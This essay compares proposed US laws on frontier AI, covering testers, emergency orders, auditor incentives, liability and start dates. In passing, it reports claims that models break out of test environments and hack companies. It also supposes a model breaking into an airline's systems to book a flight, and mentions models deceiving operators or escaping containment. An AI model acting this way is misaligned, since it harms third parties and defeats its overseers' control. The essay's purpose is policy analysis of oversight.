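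The table's entries for FRONTIER come from the July bill. The other entries come from the comparison by Hashim and colleagues and from Hashim's (2026) analysis of the leaked draft, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, both published in Transformer. A dash means those articles don't give the detail.

| | FRONTIER (July) | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
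| **Body** | New under secretary in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with a large role for CAISI | Commerce Department |
| **Trigger** | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Advanced models | Frontier models | Frontier developers |
| **Who tests** | Auditors that the government licenses and the developer hires | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Evaluators that certify themselves |
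| **Who can block a release, and on what standard** | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | The government, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| **In-house models** | Audits, quarterly summaries and emergency orders | — | Tests before in-house use | Some provisions on containment failures and automated research |
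| **Pace limits** | None | — | CAISI can limit growth in capabilities or inputs | — |
| **Liability** | Ordinary law for developers, near-immunity for auditors | — | Developers liable for unintended actions against third parties | — |
| **State laws** | Cancels rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Cancels frontier laws and stops states suspending models |
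| **Funding** | Fees, but only for a register of developers | — | — | — |
| **Start date** | Rules in 180 days, safety plans after a year, full assessments later | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | — |
| **Appeal** | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court | — | — | A court decides from the start |

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' 74-page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers nearly everything a specification should, except who pays. It sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, the bill counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody has been hurt.

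The middle tier covers companies that, over the past three years, also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. Companies in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough. Calder, which spends $4 billion a year and earns $20 billion, would be in the top tier.

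Ferrier and Dunmore would escape all three tiers because none of their models passes the computing threshold. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier, however powerful its in-house model, because a company needs both the spending and the revenue to move up. The under secretary can raise the thresholds but can't lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, many of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could change it to cover them. Changing "increase" to "adjust" in one clause and "both" to "either" in two others would fix much of this, though covering Ferrier and Dunmore would still require a trigger based on what their models can do.

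The auditor has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Calder 4 will add $500 billion to the economy and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A 4% chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of $400 billion, which is less than the benefit, so the model could pass. Comparing benefits with risks is reasonable, and it avoids banning everything that nobody can prove harmless. But the definition also needs a maximum acceptable risk that applies however large the benefits are.

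If the auditor reports that Calder 4's safeguards fail, Calder has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The auditor then has a week to give an opinion on that response, and the under secretary gets a report within 30 days of the original finding. Calder can be fined up to $1 million a day for not responding, but no clause plainly requires it to repair the safeguards. One clause requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but those rules might apply only to auditors. Without an emergency order, customers could keep using a model that an official auditor considers unsafe. Congress could add a sentence requiring the developer to make the repairs or win an appeal against them.

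The bill gives the new under secretary 180 days to write rules on safety plans, auditors and model updates, about half the time such rules often take, and provides no budget for the work. The full assessments are due a year after the government licenses the first auditor that can take on a client. If nobody qualifies, or an under secretary who dislikes the law never issues a licence, the assessments never start. Setting a fixed date, and having CAISI do the assessments if no auditor is ready, would keep the lack of a licensed auditor from blocking them.

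The July version would also cancel state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports from the day it became law. The federal duty to have a safety plan would start a year later, so there might be a period when neither applies. The state rules would be canceled for every AI developer, including small ones that the federal duties leave out. For example, California couldn't require Dunmore to disclose its tests for dangerous abilities, and federal law wouldn't require it either.

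Trahan's revision largely removes this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place. But Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

### What people said about FRONTIER

The July bill had supporters in both parties and outside Congress. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), liked its focus on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Scott Peters, another sponsor, preferred uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty state laws, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. A statement on the congressional press release site Capitol Releases announced support from the consumer group Public Knowledge and said the sponsors had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks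 of comments. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called those seven weeks, from discussion draft to bill, fast for Congress on any subject.

Other safety advocates found it too weak, as in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Citizen, another consumer group, had been much harsher about the June draft that FRONTIER grew out of. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*, it called the draft a "disastrous proposal" that big technology companies were "celebrating". It objected that Congress would take powers from the states and rely on federal testing that didn't exist yet. The July bill takes less power from the states, but the second objection still applies because the bill's auditors don't exist either.

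FRONTIER goes well beyond what companies have already promised to do, so the charge of regulatory capture is weaker than their enthusiasm for the bill might suggest. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, so a duty to have an auditor adds less than it would have a year ago. But FRONTIER's auditors would judge the safety plans themselves and send their findings straight to the government, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version.

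### The MONITOR Act

MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's press release calls the bill "commonsense regulations" for the most dangerous AI development. The Trump administration already decides informally which models can go on sale, so the bill's main benefit could be to make those decisions lawful and predictable.

Independent organisations would do the testing, so the regulator would need fewer testers than under SAFE AI. It would still need people who can tell a good test report from a bad one, because a refusal could cost Calder billions, and its lawyers would examine every sentence of the refusal.

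If MONITOR backfired, it would most likely be by causing delays. An overloaded office could keep safe models off the market for months, and a vindictive one could deliberately do the same to a single company. The White House and some congressional Republicans prefer voluntary standards and self-regulation, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). They would probably call it overreach to require approval before release. To prevent unfair delays, MONITOR would need the safeguards described earlier for any power to approve, including published criteria, a deadline and quick court review. It should also explicitly cover in-house use.

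### The SAFE AI draft

SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, emphasises clear rules and the freedom of Utah and other states to add safeguards.

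Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, mainly because it deals with the pace of development. CAISI could make a developer limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or limit the inputs used to build them, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capabilities would need a measure that both sides accepted and developers couldn't game. The draft would be easier to enforce if CAISI had to use input limits until it had published a capability test and shown that it worked.

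The liability section would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a customer asked Calder 4 to book a flight and it broke into an airline's computers to find a seat, the airline could demand compensation from Calder. Ball's protection for misuse by customers would not apply to this kind of accident. Khan, discussing OpenAI's blueprint, argued that liability for severe harm gives a developer's other duties consequences, but that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part. The word "unintended" is difficult to apply here, because Calder might argue that it doesn't cover something the company knew the model sometimes did and had warned customers about.

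SAFE AI assumes more government capacity than any other proposal. In the earlier calculation, testing 36 releases a year at 40 person-weeks each took 33 evaluators. If developers also used three in-house versions for every model they released, the office would need about 131 evaluators to run 144 tests a year. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would cost about $46 million a year, while Congress gave CAISI $10 million for all its work in 2026. With only 33 evaluators, the tests would become shallow or the queue very long. The bill should define which in-house versions are different enough to need a new test, and should fund the evaluators in the same law.

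### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would also have outside evaluators assess developers for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would not need a licence. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer easy audits, as under Illinois's law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, objects that a law cancelling state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change with the technology.

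Commerce would have to go to a federal court to block a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

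Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. Four months earlier, the government had shut down Anthropic's two best models with a letter that gave no detailed reasons. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this experience distorted the draft by making Anthropic more afraid of rules aimed at itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

Hashim does think the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Other helpful changes would be to license the evaluators, let Commerce update the standards, and require the judge to weigh the danger of doing nothing.

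### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a ban.

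If nobody could control a superintelligence, this bill makes more sense than any system of tests, because there would be no safe version to approve. But its effect depends on how it defines the precursors. An article in Reason argues that it would criminalise AI that people already use. If that's right, the government would have to recall existing products as well as stop future ones, and developers would have a strong incentive to move their work abroad or hide it. Measurable definitions would help, as would starting with a narrower ban. In November, Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a priority for the next Congress.

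### Plans without a bill

Senator Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and likely to chair it in January, so her plans matter more than most. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles. NIST would set the standards, with closer review for systems that can improve themselves. Government and private testers would both examine models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that testing for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while private testers could look for models that deceive their operators. This division is sensible, but the framework has no legislative text, and Cantwell's staff had not decided how to enforce it. Londono's argument for a single preemptive statute was a response to this framework.

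In September, three other senators (Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar) were negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would create a duty of care, let the government block certain models subject to a challenge in court, and override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should test models. Cruz has called for "independent judges", while Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts.

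Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law much stricter than the draft his company, Anthropic, had circulated a month before. The law would place evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". That label would fit a rule that Anthropic could afford and smaller rivals couldn't, but a compulsory wait would slow Anthropic too. The best evidence of Anthropic's position will be whether its next draft bill contains these provisions.

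### Government testers or hired auditors

Private auditors can pay enough to hire people from the AI companies, and the government usually can't. Fathom adds that FRONTIER would let competing auditors improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and would let the government revoke the licence of any auditor whose work fails. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said he wants auditors to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

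The July bill makes auditors only partly accountable. If a model causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the licensed auditor that assessed it only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The auditor's main worry is losing its licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence if a model the auditor verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the auditor had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer then failed to make.

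That exception gives the auditor a strong reason to put bad news in writing, which is valuable when its client would rather not read it. But it also gives the auditor a reason to list every fault it can imagine, to avoid blame for leaving one out. An under secretary who receives such a long list twice a year will need a way to find the few faults that matter.

Calder would still choose its own auditor. The bill forbids developers from linking an auditor's pay to the result of the yearly compliance check, but leaves the equivalent rules for the more important assessment to the under secretary. Auditors would have so few possible clients that they would be reluctant to lose one. The under secretary could solve most of this problem by assigning the auditors and changing them every few years.

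Evaluators on a government salary don't depend on Calder's fees. By working in the building, they would also learn things that no report contains, such as which safety test the engineers privately consider useless. But people who share an office for years tend to become friendly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners inside the big banks, and one of them, Carmen Segarra, claimed the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. SAFE AI's evaluators should therefore rotate regularly between companies and be able to send findings directly to a second office.

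### Approval, an order or a lawsuit

Suppose Calder wants to release Calder 4 in June, and tests suggest a 40% chance that it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under MONITOR, Calder would have to wait for approval, and a regulator worried by the evidence could refuse it, so the uncertainty would count against Calder.

Under Anthropic's draft, Calder could release the model, and the Commerce Department would have to sue to stop it. The department would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report on the leak. If the judge asked whether the danger was more likely than not, as civil courts usually do, a 40% chance wouldn't be enough. Even a good case would take time, and winning in August would be too late if Calder had already published the weights.

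FRONTIER is closer to an emergency power than to either of these. The commerce secretary could order Calder to stop based on a preliminary finding, and the order would take effect immediately. Calder could face fines of up to $10 million a day for ignoring it, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. Calder would have ten days to ask for a hearing at the department, which would then have 30 days to decide. The first order would last up to 45 days. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and keep renewing it.

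The standard is looser than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Under a literal reading, the secretary would only have to find that a material risk exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen. A 40% chance of helping to make a virus could well qualify. But a judge might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so the drafters should say which meaning they intend.

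Calder couldn't ask an ordinary court to review the first order until a final one replaced it. The controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so officials could repeat them under FRONTIER without having to defend them to a judge, except against a constitutional challenge. The secretary would at least have to give a preliminary reason and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. But the under secretary, whose office is supposed to have the expertise, couldn't veto the order.

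FRONTIER forbids officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have made the June letter much harder to defend. But an official could get round the rule by giving a different reason, such as the "diversion risks" mentioned in the commerce secretary's June announcement. Congress could extend the rule to any restriction based on what a model can do, and require a judge's approval for a first order to last longer than a week.

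### Eighteen months

If Congress passed SAFE AI on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. The officials who spent those 18 months writing the standards might never apply them, and their successors could start rewriting them immediately.

AI could change a great deal in that time. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in hacking by six or seven months, so an ability that alarmed Congress in July 2027 could be free to download in about half the time it would take the evaluators to arrive. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks full recursive self-improvement might come as early as 2027, according to Hashim. If it does, the limits on automated research would take effect only after it had arrived.

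A good reason for the delay is that it takes time to hire evaluators, write standards and take comments on them. Starting early with untrained staff could produce the weak tests and false assurance that make a rule backfire. FRONTIER isn't necessarily faster. If its rules took six months and the first auditor got a licence six months later, developers could wait until two years after the law passed to begin the full assessments.

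SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary emergency power almost immediately, but without the evaluators who could tell when to use it. For 18 months, the secretary would depend on whatever CAISI could learn under its voluntary agreements. The draft would be safer if the evaluators' right to enter companies and see models took effect at the same time as the emergency power, and the binding standards followed later. A few good evaluators inside each company could do useful work in the first month, even before the standards were written.

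### Which assumptions favour which bill

A person's choice among these proposals should depend heavily on who they expect to run the regulator. Someone who expects competent officials and ample funding from Congress has good reason to prefer SAFE AI, whose evaluators would see the most and could act before a model was released. If CAISI's budget stays near $10 million, FRONTIER looks better, because developers would pay for the testing. A weak office could still do harm by licensing bad auditors, but it wouldn't have to test 144 models itself.

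MONITOR makes most sense if tests can find the worst dangers before release and a single bad release can't be undone. Biological weapons and open-weight models fit those conditions fairly well. The bill makes much less sense if the main danger is an AI system escaping while its developer is still using it in-house. Someone who fears that most has more reason to care about SAFE AI's early access and pace limits, or about a ban if they think no supervision would be enough.

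The case for Anthropic's draft is strongest if officials are more likely to abuse the power to stop a model than to need it. June's events make abuse a reasonable fear, but the draft is written as if it were almost the only one. Someone who is also seriously worried that officials will need the power could support FRONTIER's emergency order with a judge involved from the first week.

Whether a bill would help also depends on how often one expects Congress to legislate on AI. If it will pass only one frontier AI law in the next ten years, the power to tighten the rules later matters a great deal, and a bill that locks in weak standards or cancels state laws could be worse than waiting. If Congress will return to the subject every year or two, FRONTIER's reports and audits would be a more acceptable start, since legislators could use the findings to write the next law.
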